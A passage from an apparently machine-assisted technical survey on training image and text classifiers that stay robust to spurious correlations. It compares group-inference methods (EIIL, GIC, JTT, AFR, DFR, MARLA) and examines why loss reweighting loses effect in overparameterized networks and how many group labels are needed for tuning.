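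A relationship is *invariant* if it stays the same across collections of data, or environments. For example, a waterbird's features are the same in any collection of photographs, but the link between birds and backgrounds depends on who took the pictures. In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (EIIL), Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021) hold a trained network fixed and search for the division of the training data that most violates invariance.

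If the network has learned only the background, the most damaging division of Waterbirds separates the 4,555 images with matching backgrounds from the 240 others. A water background then always indicates a waterbird in the first set and never in the second. EIIL passes the two sets to group DRO as pseudo-group labels. Its search depends on the network having learned the shortcut, and it finds little if the network has also memorized every exception. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (Han and Zou, 2024) reports that EIIL's worst-group accuracy was 77.2% on Waterbirds and 81.7% on CelebA, compared with 83.8% and 81.5% for JTT.

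Han and Zou's own method, GIC (group inference via data comparison), gets its second environment from outside the training set. It needs a comparison dataset with a different mix of groups, for which they mostly use the validation set without its group labels. GIC trains a small classifier to output a guessed attribute $\hat a$ by minimizing

$$H(y, \hat a) - \gamma\, \text{KL}\big(P_{\text{train}}(y \mid \hat a)\,\|\,P_{\text{comp}}(y \mid \hat a)\big).$$

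The first term is the cross-entropy between the label and the guess $\hat a$, which is low when $\hat a$ predicts the label well in the training set. A guess based on the bird itself would also predict the label well, so the second term rewards a guess whose relationship to the label changes between the datasets. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far apart the two conditional distributions are, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the second term.

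Waterbirds suits GIC well. In the training set, 85% of the images with water show a waterbird, but in the validation set only 22% do, because the dataset's designers broke the correlation there. CelebA offers almost no such contrast, since blond men make up 0.85% of its training set and 0.92% of its validation set. Han and Zou acknowledge that when the two sets have the same mix of groups, GIC reduces to guessing from an ordinary classifier. Yet its gains are larger on CelebA than on Waterbirds, so the term that compares the two sets probably explains only part of its success.

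If the validation set has no class labels either, GIC compares the distributions of the features instead. It can also build a comparison set by sampling separately from the examples an ERM network gets wrong and those it gets right. Han and Zou did this for Waterbirds and CelebA, using the pooled training and validation data. Worst-group accuracy was 85.7% on Waterbirds and 87.5% on CelebA, compared with 86.3% and 89.4% for the standard version.

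### Disagreement, and a few true labels

Two networks that rely on the background to different degrees are more likely to disagree on images where bird and background conflict. They agree on most images because the background usually predicts the right label. The networks may be separate models or the same model at an early and a late stage of training. LaBonte and colleagues (2023) use this signal in SELF, which selects held-out examples by misclassification or disagreement and retrains only the network's last layer on them. Measuring disagreement does not require class labels, so it can help choose which examples to label. However, networks can also disagree on images that are ambiguous for reasons unrelated to the group.

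A more direct approach is to predict the attribute. Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA), from Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022), starts with true attribute labels for a small set of examples. It trains an attribute predictor on these and the unlabelled training data, combines each predicted attribute with the known class label to form a pseudo-group label, and runs group DRO. Because the labels specify which attribute to predict, such as the background, SSA doesn't rely on a network's errors lining up with that attribute, but it also can't discover an attribute that nobody has thought to label.

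### Signals proposed in 2026

Kumar looks for the minority after training, when the training loss is near zero everywhere. The idea is that the network classifies most images by a shared rule but fits the exceptions using details specific to each image, which makes those predictions fragile. Kumar blurs each training image, with a blur about a tenth of the image's width, and flags the image if the predicted class changes. The method needs two predictions per image but no group labels or early stopping.

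On Waterbirds, blurring changed the prediction for 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, but for only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Kumar then retrained the network, drawing equally often from the flagged and unflagged images of each label. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the same procedure used true groups. These results come from one run on one dataset, and Kumar did not test other amounts of blur.

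Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, look for spurious concepts instead of minority examples. They break a trained network's activations into about ten recurring patterns per class, such as sea or vegetation. Then, for held-out images that the network misclassifies, they shift the activations one step in the direction that corrects the prediction. This step tends to switch the sea pattern on for waterbirds that the network missed and off for landbirds that it mistook for waterbirds. A pattern's bias score is the average of how consistently these two changes occur.

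Removing the patterns with scores above 0.55, without retraining, raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 45.9% to 63.8% over ten runs. Removing the same number of random patterns gave 43.7%. Vitry and colleagues chose the 0.55 threshold after checking scores against the known backgrounds, so Waterbirds was not a blind test. They reused the Waterbirds settings on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%. Random removal gave 45.4%, but its results varied so much that the comparison is weak. The method also needs enough misclassified images, which a network with few errors may not produce.

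Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, use an image-generating model to split each picture into concepts. They train a simple classifier on these concepts and treat the ones that influence it most as spurious, which gives every image a pseudo-group label. They report the best worst-group accuracy among methods without group labels on four benchmarks. One weakness of the scoring rule is that a concept that captures the bird itself would also influence the classifier strongly, and the rule has nothing like GIC's second term to exclude it.

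### How the methods compare

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these methods. The paper's proposed method, POTER, weights training examples by how well they match a reference set of validation examples with known groups. Three of the others start from an ordinary ERM network. CnC uses that network's predictions to pair examples of the same class that probably differ in the spurious attribute, then trains a second network to give them similar representations. AFR (automatic feature reweighting) retrains the last layer with more weight on examples the network predicts poorly. LEIA finds the directions in feature space where errors concentrate and corrects the network's output along them.

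The table gives worst-group accuracy. CMNIST is a set of coloured digits in which colour agrees with the label for 80% of the training images and 10% of the test images. A quarter of its labels are wrong by design, which limits accuracy to about 75%.

| Method | Source of the signal | CMNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 3.4% | 62.6% | 47.7% | 58.6% |
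| JTT | Errors of a first model | 67.3% | 83.8% | 81.5% | 69.3% |
| CnC | Predictions of a first model | – | 88.5% | 88.8% | 68.9% |
| AFR | Losses of a first model | 53.5% | 90.4% | 82.0% | 68.7% |
| LEIA | Directions of a first model's errors | 56.0% | 90.7% | 85.0% | 72.9% |
| GIC | Comparison with a second dataset | 72.2% | 86.3% | 89.4% | 72.5% |
| SSA | Attribute predictor | 71.1% | 89.0% | 89.8% | 69.9% |
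| POTER | Match to a reference set | 72.5% | 90.9% | 90.4% | 71.0% |
| Group DRO | True training group labels | 73.1% | 90.6% | 89.3% | 69.0% |

The conditions are only roughly comparable, because Jo and colleagues took most baseline figures from earlier papers. When they ran AFR themselves, they got 88.3% on Waterbirds and 66.2% on CivilComments, both more than two points lower than in the table. JTT's 83.8% on Waterbirds is three points below Liu and colleagues' own figure, so gaps of two or three points mean little. All the methods between ERM and group DRO also had validation group labels, but JTT uses them only to choose its settings, while SSA and POTER use them in training.

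The larger differences depend on the dataset. AFR and LEIA, which use a first model's failures, do as well on Waterbirds as methods that identify the attribute more directly, but worse on CelebA and CMNIST. Wrong labels probably account for much of the gap on CMNIST, since a mislabelled digit also looks like a failure. The methods differ least on CivilComments, which fits the earlier finding that balancing its two labels achieves most of the gain.

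LfF, GEORGE and EIIL are missing from the comparison, as are the other 2026 methods. Jo and colleagues tested SELF only on data with added label errors.

### Does better guessing lead to better accuracy?

The methods in the table differ in how they use the guess as well as in its quality, so the table can't show how much the quality matters. Han and Zou ran a more useful test by passing guesses from three sources to the same training methods. These included group DRO and Mixup, which trains on blends of two examples chosen so that the attribute stops predicting the label. The bottom row shows their figures for the same methods with true group labels.

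| Source of the groups | Group DRO, Waterbirds | Group DRO, CelebA | Mixup, Waterbirds | Mixup, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of an ERM model | 75.6% | 77.2% | 82.1% | 80.6% |
| Environment inference | 77.2% | 81.7% | 85.7% | 84.9% |
| GIC | 80.2% | 82.1% | 86.3% | 89.4% |
| True labels | 89.9% | 87.2% | 89.2% | 89.3% |

Accuracy rises with the quality of the guess in nearly every column. SSA, which also ends in group DRO but learns its guess from true attribute labels, reaches 89.0% on Waterbirds and 89.8% on CelebA. This supports Han and Zou's view that inaccurate groups are a large part of why these methods fall short. But the choice of training method matters about as much. With GIC's guesses, accuracy on Waterbirds ranges from 80.2% with group DRO to 86.3% with Mixup. With JTT's kind of upweighting, using GIC's guesses instead of the ERM model's errors raised accuracy on Waterbirds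 by only 0.3 points.

These results also don't show whether precision or recall matters, because GIC had higher recall for the minority groups and, on almost all datasets, higher precision too. Despite the word "preciser" in their title, Han and Zou name high recall as GIC's main advantage, since it gives the final model more varied minority examples.

### Precision against recall

Kumar argues that precision matters much less than recall. The blur test flagged 462 images, about twice the true number of minority images. It found 169 of the 240 minority images, for a recall of 70.4% and a precision of 36.6%. The method still achieved 82% of the improvement in worst-group accuracy that came from using the true groups. In Kumar's view, giving extra weight to an ordinary image does little harm, but a minority image that the test misses gets no extra weight.

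The results for the individual groups support this argument less well. Recall was about 70% in both minority groups, but the flag rates imply a precision of 51% among waterbirds and 34% among landbirds. Accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, most of the way to the 85.8% reached with true groups. Accuracy for landbirds on water, where the guess was less precise, rose from 77.8% to 81.0%, only 27% of the way to the 89.7% reached with true groups.

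Arithmetic suggests a reason. Suppose a label has $N$ training examples, $m$ of them in the minority, and the guess has recall $r$ and precision $p$. The flagged set then contains $rm/p$ examples. Kumar draws half of each label's examples from the flagged set and half from the rest, so the minority's share of the draws is

$$\frac{p}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{m(1-r)}{N - rm/p}.$$

The second term is small when the minority is rare, at 0.8% for both labels here. Precision therefore almost entirely determines how much weight the minority gets, and recall determines how many different images share that weight. Landbirds on water made up about 18% of the landbirds drawn, and waterbirds on land about 26% of the waterbirds, whereas both figures would be 50% with the true groups. The background still predicted the label in 78% of the draws, so part of the shortcut remained.

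Similarly, in JTT a group's share of the final training mixture can't exceed its share of the error set, however large the upweight factor. But a group can do well without a large share. On Waterbirds, nearly all the landbirds in JTT's error set were on water, but the set left out most landbirds on water. It included nearly all the waterbirds on land, but also almost three waterbirds on water for every one on land. Both minority groups reached at least 86.7% accuracy, so with tuned settings a guess can work if it is precise but incomplete, or nearly complete but imprecise.

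Precision also depends on whose groups count as correct. Of the people in CelebA whose gender GIC guessed wrongly, 91.7% were women with short hair and the rest were men with long hair. Using a different method, Vitry and colleagues also found that the suspicious patterns for blond hair seemed to capture its shape and length, and matched the gender labels only weakly. If networks rely on hair length, a guess based on hair length may describe the shortcut better than the official groups do, even though it scores as less precise.

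Han and Zou think such errors hurt methods that resample, because short-haired blond women, who belong to a well-represented group, take up places in the guessed group of blond men. They think the same errors may help Mixup, which needs pairs that look different. The evidence for this benefit is slight, since Mixup with GIC's groups scored 0.1 points higher than Mixup with true groups on CelebA but 2.9 points lower on Waterbirds.

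Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, also compared true and guessed groups. They ran each correction method that needs group labels once with true labels and once with labels from a tool that clusters heatmaps of the pixels that influenced each decision. The tool struggled when the features were complex or the minority was very small. The comparison shows how much an imperfect guess reduces performance in practice, but it doesn't separate the effects of precision and recall, because both change at once.

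To separate the effects of precision and recall, researchers could add errors to true group labels. On CelebA, they could fix recall at 70% by keeping that share of the 1,387 blond men in the flagged set, then add blond women until precision fell to 70%, 35% and 10%. In a second series, they could hold precision at 35% and vary recall. Every run would need the same balance between blond and non-blond people, because JTT's results show that false positives can help by correcting that balance. Half of the runs should add blond women at random and half should add those with short hair, since real methods make systematic errors.

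The test should also compare two ways of weighting the flagged examples. In the first, their total weight would stay fixed, so lower precision would leave less for the blond men. In the second, researchers would raise the total to keep the blond men's share constant wherever precision allows it. If accuracy under the second method barely changed as precision dropped but fell as recall dropped, Kumar would be right, and imprecise guesses would need only better-tuned weights. If accuracy still fell as precision dropped, false positives would be doing harm beyond taking weight from the blond men, and better inference would be worth the effort. Neither Han and Zou nor Kumar ran such a test.

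## Does upweighting still work in a network that can fit every example?

However they select examples, JTT and most of its successors end by training a model with those examples weighted more heavily. A weight multiplies an example's loss, so it has little effect when that loss is close to zero. Large networks can reach that point on every training example, and then a weight of 100 gives almost the same total loss as a weight of 1.

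### Why the weights stop mattering

Suppose example $i$ has a positive weight $q_i$, so that training minimizes $\sum_i q_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$. Any $\theta$ with zero loss on every example minimizes this sum, whatever the weights are. A network with more parameters than training examples usually has many such solutions. They all have the same weighted loss, so the one that training reaches depends on where it starts and how it proceeds.

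A linear model with squared loss is the simplest case. Each gradient step adds a multiple of each training input to the parameters, and the example weights only change the multiples. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one reachable set of parameters fits every label, so training ends there regardless of the weights. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, demonstrated this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

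In classification, the usual loss never quite reaches zero. With labels $y_i = \pm 1$ and a linear classifier, let $m_i = y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i$ be the margin of example $i$, which is positive when the prediction is right. For a confident correct prediction the loss is close to $e^{-m_i}$, and

$$q_i\, e^{-m_i} = e^{-(m_i - \log q_i)}.$$

A weight of 100 therefore acts like subtracting $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ from the margin. If the data are *separable*, meaning that some $\theta$ classifies every example correctly, then scaling up that $\theta$ lowers every loss. The margins grow without limit, and 4.6 becomes negligible beside them. The direction of $\theta$ tends to the maximum-margin classifier,

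$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_{\|\theta\|=1}\ \min_i\ y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i,$$

which contains no weights.

Suppose a classifier predicts from the sign of $sx + b$ and is trained on one positive example at $+1$ and one negative example at $-1$. If the positive example has weight 100, the loss for a given slope $s$ is lowest when $b \approx 2.3$, which puts the boundary $2.3/s$ away from the midpoint, towards the negative example. The shift is 0.23 at a slope of 10 and 0.12 at a slope of 20. As the slope grows, the boundary approaches the midpoint. With a constant step size, however, the slope grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, so the shift shrinks slowly.

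Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found the same fading in ordinary networks. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images were classified as dogs. After enough epochs, most weight ratios gave results indistinguishable from no weighting. Models trained with different weights agreed on 82% of test labels on average, compared with 78% for models that differed only in their random starting point.

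Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explained this formally for fixed weights in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Zhai and colleagues extended the theory to weights that change during training, as in group DRO. Their main condition is that the weights settle at positive values. JTT's fixed weights meet this condition, but CVaR DRO's may not, since most examples have a weight of zero at any given time. For squared loss, Zhai and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently wide network trained with weights that meet the condition makes nearly the same predictions as one trained by ERM. These theorems assume that the model is linear or extremely wide and that training continues indefinitely.

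### Stopping early and penalizing large parameters

Since the weights affect the course of training more than the final result, one remedy is to stop training early. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four kinds of digit, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Without weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but could not separate the two rare ones until step 183. With weights, it improved on all four together and was doing well by about step 70.

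They explain this with a simplified model in which the time needed to learn each distinction is proportional to $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ measures how strongly the distinction appears in the labels. If the common classes are $R$ times as large as the rare ones, $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{R}$ times as large for the distinction between common classes as for the one between rare classes. With $R = 10$, the rare distinction takes about 3.2 times as long to learn. Weighting each class by the inverse square root of its size cancels this difference, but training still reaches the same final model with or without the weights. The imbalance is between classes, so the result applies to hidden groups only by analogy.

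The other remedy is an $\ell_2$ penalty, which stops the parameters from growing without limit. In the two-point example, a penalty that holds the slope at 10 leaves the boundary permanently shifted by 0.23. But the penalty has to be strong enough to make the network fit its training data noticeably worse, as it was in the original group DRO experiments. Zhai and colleagues proved for wide networks with squared loss that if the penalized training loss still falls below $\epsilon$, the predictions differ from those of unpenalized ERM by at most roughly $\sqrt{\epsilon}$.

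Byrd and Lipton found that an $\ell_2$ penalty restored some of the weights' effect, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. They saw a practical problem in this, because if a weight's effect depends on the penalty, the same upweight factor can have different effects under different penalties, and the two have to be chosen together. A weight's effect also depends on when training stops. These dependencies probably help explain why JTT's best factors range from 6 to 100 across datasets, and they make JTT rely more on validation group labels.

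### Removing examples instead of upweighting others

Discarding majority examples changes which points the network has to fit, so it still has an effect when the network fits every remaining example. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues compared upweighting with discarding, using true group labels, in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020). On CelebA, they weighted the groups equally and varied the width of the network. The narrowest network, which could not fit all its training data, had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%. Networks wide enough to fit all the data fell below 40%, although their average accuracy was higher. When they discarded examples until the groups were equal in size, keeping 3.4% of the data, a large network reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%.

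Sagawa and colleagues' explanation is that training favours solutions that memorize few examples. On Waterbirds, a network that relies on the background only has to memorize the 240 exceptions. One that relies on the bird has to memorize every image in which the bird is hard to recognize, and there may be more of those. After subsampling to 56 images per group, the background rule fails on 112 of 224 images, so relying on it no longer reduces memorization. They proved a version of this for a linear model. The maximum-margin classifier is the one with the smallest parameter norm that fits the data with a fixed margin. The squared norm it needs grows with the number of minority examples if it uses the spurious feature, and with the total number of examples if it uses the true one.

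Subsampling groups requires group labels. Without them, one can still subsample classes, but whether this helps depends on which class the small groups are in. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) found that cutting the larger class down to the size of the smaller one helped on CelebA and hurt on Waterbirds. In CelebA, the blond men belong to the smaller class, so all 1,387 of them stay and their share of the data rises from 0.9% to about 2.9%. In Waterbirds, the landbirds on water belong to the larger class, so their number drops from 184 to about 56.

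Upweighting the smaller class, or sampling it more often, failed differently. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose and then collapsed during long training, ending no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues attribute this to overfitting the few minority examples that training repeats most often. They deliberately trained for longer than usual (about three times as long on CelebA), and well-tuned early stopping seems to prevent most of the collapse. Discarding part of the larger class and then sampling the classes equally did better than either approach alone on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

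When a model is too small to fit everything, weighting has the advantage because it uses all the data, as *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) points out. This is often the situation when only the last layer of a network is being trained. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derived the best weight for that case, assuming two classes with bell-shaped feature distributions and squared loss. If the rare class has a share $\pi$ of the data, and $\delta$ is the number of features divided by the number of examples, the weight that equalizes the two error rates is

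$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi - \delta}.$$

The first term is the usual ratio of class sizes. With $\pi = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.2$, that ratio is 4 but the best weight is 7. If $\delta$ exceeds $2\pi$, no weight is large enough to equalize the errors. Weighting also beat subsampling in this model, because discarding data raises $\delta$. In tests on real images, the formula correctly predicted that smaller samples need heavier weights, but the weight it gave was not always the best one.

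### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) asked whether a network that relies on the background has learned anything about the bird. They trained networks by ERM on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird, and tested them on the original images and on birds against a plain grey background.

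| Backgrounds that match in training | Worst-group accuracy, original images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

With the background removed, all three networks recognized the birds about equally well, including the one trained without any minority images. The networks had learned the bird's features, but their last layers gave too much weight to the background.

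Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), therefore keeps the features fixed and uses logistic regression to fit a new last layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers of images from each group. Held-out images work better than training images, probably because a network's features for images it has memorized are not representative of its features for new ones. A linear layer also has far fewer parameters than the whole network, and *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) notes that this limited capacity acts as regularization and helps sample weights take effect.

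DFR can only use features that the network has learned. In another of Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, each image combined an easy digit with a harder photograph of a car or truck. When the digit perfectly predicted the label in training, they could not recover the harder feature well from the network. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested DFR on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it could raise worst-group accuracy but remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

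DFR needs group labels for its held-out set. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), from Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, replaces them with the first model's own predictions. It trains a network by ERM on 80% of the training data until convergence, then refits the last layer on the other 20%. Each of those examples gets a weight

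$$\mu_i \propto \frac{e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}}{n_{y_i}},$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the first model gave to the correct label, and $n_{y_i}$ is the number of examples in this 20% that share the label of example $i$. AFR then rescales the weights to sum to one. The setting $\gamma$ controls how strongly AFR favours badly predicted examples. At $\gamma = 4.4$, an example with $\hat p = 0.1$ counts 34 times as much as one of the same class with $\hat p = 0.9$. A penalty keeps the new last layer close to the old one, which protects accuracy on the majority.

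On Waterbirds, with $\gamma = 4.4$, the four groups' shares of the total weight were 23%, 15%, 31% and 31%, much closer to balance than in the original data. Unlike JTT, AFR doesn't need to stop training the first model early, because it weights only images that model never trained on. Refitting takes less than a minute once the features are stored. However, a mislabelled image also gets a low $\hat p$ and therefore a high weight.

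### What explains the success of last-layer retraining

The second stage may help even without better-balanced data. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023), which introduced SELF, compared two ways of using the same training set. The first trained a whole network on all of it with balanced classes. The second trained the network on 95% and refitted the last layer on the remaining 5%, again with balanced classes but the same imbalance between groups. The second did better, a result the paper called a "free lunch".

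Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tried to explain this and rejected their initial hypothesis, which had two parts. The first was *neural collapse*, in which the features of all training examples in a class shrink towards a single point. Majority images would dominate that point and bias the last layer, while held-out images would stay spread out. The second was that refitting the last layer on the held-out images would produce a maximum-margin classifier, which can be more robust under some conditions.

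Neither part held up on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI. A measure of within-class spread did not approach zero even after more than three times the usual number of training steps, and it was similar on training and held-out data. The refitted layer was still some way from the maximum-margin classifier after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's smallest margin also predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53. The slow convergence is useful, because a last layer trained for a normal length of time is apparently still far from the limit where weights stop mattering.

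The remaining, simpler hypothesis is that last-layer retraining helps when the held-out data are better balanced between groups than the training data. Hill and colleagues varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups in each stage, keeping the total amount of data fixed. Retraining clearly beat ERM only when the held-out set was better balanced, and it did worse when the held-out set was less balanced. The worst-group accuracies of ERM and retraining were strongly correlated on Waterbirds and CivilComments, with average correlations above 0.9. On CelebA the average was about 0.75, and one of the five coefficients was only 0.35.

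On the standard datasets, with no class balancing in either stage, retraining on data as imbalanced as the training set never clearly improved on ERM. The "free lunch" came largely from a weak baseline, because the 2023 comparison sampled the rarer class more often while training the whole network, which causes the collapse on CelebA and CivilComments. On Waterbirds, related experiments had retrained on half of the validation set, which is better balanced than the training set. AFR is consistent with this explanation, since it gives minority groups more weight without using group labels.

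Hill and colleagues conclude that DFR, with its perfectly balanced held-out set, is probably an upper limit for retraining methods without group labels. In their MultiNLI results, however, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, and the best mixture over-represents the majority groups. The balancing method also matters. Even with true group labels, whole-network training with upweighting collapsed on CelebA and CivilComments, and for DFR on CelebA, discarding examples consistently beat upweighting.

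Class-balanced retraining brought worst-group accuracy back to about the level of the best class-balanced ERM network, even when the first stage had used a bad balancing method. A practitioner can therefore correct the balance on a small held-out set without retraining the whole network. It is still unclear how a better-balanced set makes the last layer shift its weight from the background to the bird.

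### Larger and pretrained models

The early finding that larger networks do worse on minority groups has not held up as a general rule. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models of several sizes, including the image models ConvNeXt-V2 and Swin and the language model BERT. Larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy, but only with a suitable class-balancing method. Hill and colleagues repeated their main experiments on the two image datasets with a small Swin model and got the same pattern as with ResNet-50, though the two models are about the same size.

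For language models, the length of fine-tuning may matter more than the size of the model. BERT users typically fine-tune for three or four epochs, but Byrd and Lipton had to train BERT for more than 100 epochs before its predictions settled under the most extreme weights. So upweighting probably still has an effect in a fine-tuning run of normal length. Larger models may fit their data in fewer epochs, in which case the effect would fade sooner.

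Recent advice on fine-tuning is consistent with the theory. *STaR-DRO* (2026), a method that reweights groups during supervised fine-tuning, treats weight decay (a close relative of the $\ell_2$ penalty) as part of what makes reweighting work. It recommends values between about 0.05 and 0.15, often towards the upper end when groups are numerous or sparse. It also delays reweighting until the second epoch or later, because early losses are a poor guide to which groups are hard. But reweighting has been found to have the most effect early in training, so a method that estimates its weights from losses has only a limited period in which to use them.

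Most of the evidence still comes from small benchmarks. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) tests its method with ResNet-50 and BERT, on datasets that include Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI. The experiments that directly track how the effect of weights fades use no model larger than BERT. None of this work tests whether the effect fades within a normal fine-tuning run of a current large language model.

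## How many group labels are still needed?

JTT trains without group labels, but Liu and colleagues chose its settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. To see how much this mattered, they retuned three methods by average validation accuracy. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
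|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Learning from Failure loses the most, 34 points on Waterbirds and 53 on CelebA. ERM tuned for its worst group scored 72.6% and 47.2%, higher than any of the three methods scored when tuned for average accuracy. So on these datasets, a developer would have done better using ERM with validation group labels than using a special method with no group labels.

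These methods usually give up some average accuracy to help the worst group, so tuning them for average accuracy tends to lead back towards ERM. Liu and colleagues also found that such tuning typically selected a weaker $\ell_2$ penalty and longer training, the conditions under which example weights lose their effect.

### How small the labelled set can be

The standard validation sets are only 2 to 10 times smaller than the training sets, so labelling them is still a lot of work. Liu and colleagues therefore tuned JTT on smaller and smaller parts of them.

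| Share of validation set | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| One fifth | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| One tenth | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| One twentieth | 76.0% | 82.2% |

A tenth of the Waterbirds set is 119 images, and they were enough. With a twentieth, about 60 images, accuracy fell by more than ten points. (A caption in the paper places this drop on CelebA, but the figures and the running text show that CelebA held up at a twentieth, or 993 images.)

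The full Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, so a random sample of 60 images would contain about 7. Each mistake would lower the group's measured accuracy by about 15 points, which makes it hard to tell good settings from bad ones. The small number of examples can't be the whole explanation, because a twentieth of the CelebA set contains only about nine blond men and tuning still worked there. JTT may be less sensitive to its settings on CelebA, or the sample may have been lucky. The dip at one fifth on Waterbirds suggests that differences of two or three points are noise.

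### Class labels as a substitute

Every training set has class labels, so one replacement for group labels is to treat each class as a group. *Discovering Environments with XRM* tested this with group DRO, using no true group labels even for tuning. Worst-group accuracy was 67.3% on Waterbirds and 68.4% on CelebA, compared with 66.4% and 54.3% for ERM. With true group labels, group DRO reached 86.5% and 88.3%.

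Another option is to keep the training method and choose its settings by accuracy on the worst class. When Yang and colleagues did this, JTT scored 71.2% on Waterbirds and 48.3% on CelebA. The criterion works better when the hidden group makes up more of its class. Half the waterbirds in the Waterbirds validation set are on land, so a model that fails on them has low accuracy on the waterbird class. In CelebA, men are only about 6% of the blond people, so a model could get every blond man wrong and lose only about 6 points of accuracy on the blond class.

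Some methods depend much less than JTT on a good criterion. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, propose one called MARLA, which is apparently the method listed earlier as LEIA, since the scores are identical. It splits the training data and weights the held-out examples as AFR does, apart from AFR's correction for class size. But AFR refits the whole last layer, while MARLA finds the $k$ directions in which the weighted features vary most and adds a correction only along those:

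$$f_{\text{new}}(x) = f(x) + A^\top V_k^\top z(x).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the original network's output before it becomes probabilities, $z(x)$ is the vector of features, and $V_k$ contains the chosen directions. Training changes only $A$, a small matrix with one row per direction and one column per class.

With settings chosen by worst-class accuracy, MARLA's worst-group accuracy was 90.1% on Waterbirds and 82.8% on CelebA. Using true group labels for validation raised these figures to 90.7% and 85.0%, and added no more than 2.2 points on any of the seven datasets. MARLA's correction starts at zero, so the method starts from the ERM model, and restricting the correction to a few directions probably helps by limiting how much worse it can make that model. When Gourabathina and colleagues let the whole last layer change instead, accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 82.0%.

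Reweighting with badly chosen settings can be much worse than not reweighting at all. On GRACE, a set of hospital records of patients with acute coronary syndrome, ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 93.3%. With settings chosen by worst-class accuracy, JTT scored 67.2% and AFR 52.7%.

### Guessed groups for the validation set

In *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) use one biased classifier to guess groups for both training and validation. They start with a network trained by self-supervised learning, which learns features from images without labels, for example by matching two altered versions of the same picture. They then freeze the network and train a linear classifier on its features to predict the class. Such a simple classifier tends to rely on the shortcut, so its prediction $b(x)$ can stand in for the spurious attribute.

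To choose settings, they sort the validation images by true label and by $b(x)$, then compute a model's accuracy in each cell:

$$\min_{y,\,b}\ \Pr\left[f(x) = y \mid y,\ b(x) = b\right].$$

On Waterbirds, the cell of waterbirds that the biased classifier misclassifies as landbirds should contain mostly waterbirds on land. For tasks with many classes, Tsirigotis and colleagues use the average over cells instead of the minimum.

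The final model, ULA (unsupervised logit adjustment), starts from the self-supervised network and trains with

$$p(y \mid x) \propto \exp\left(h(x)_y + \eta \log \hat p(y \mid b(x))\right),$$

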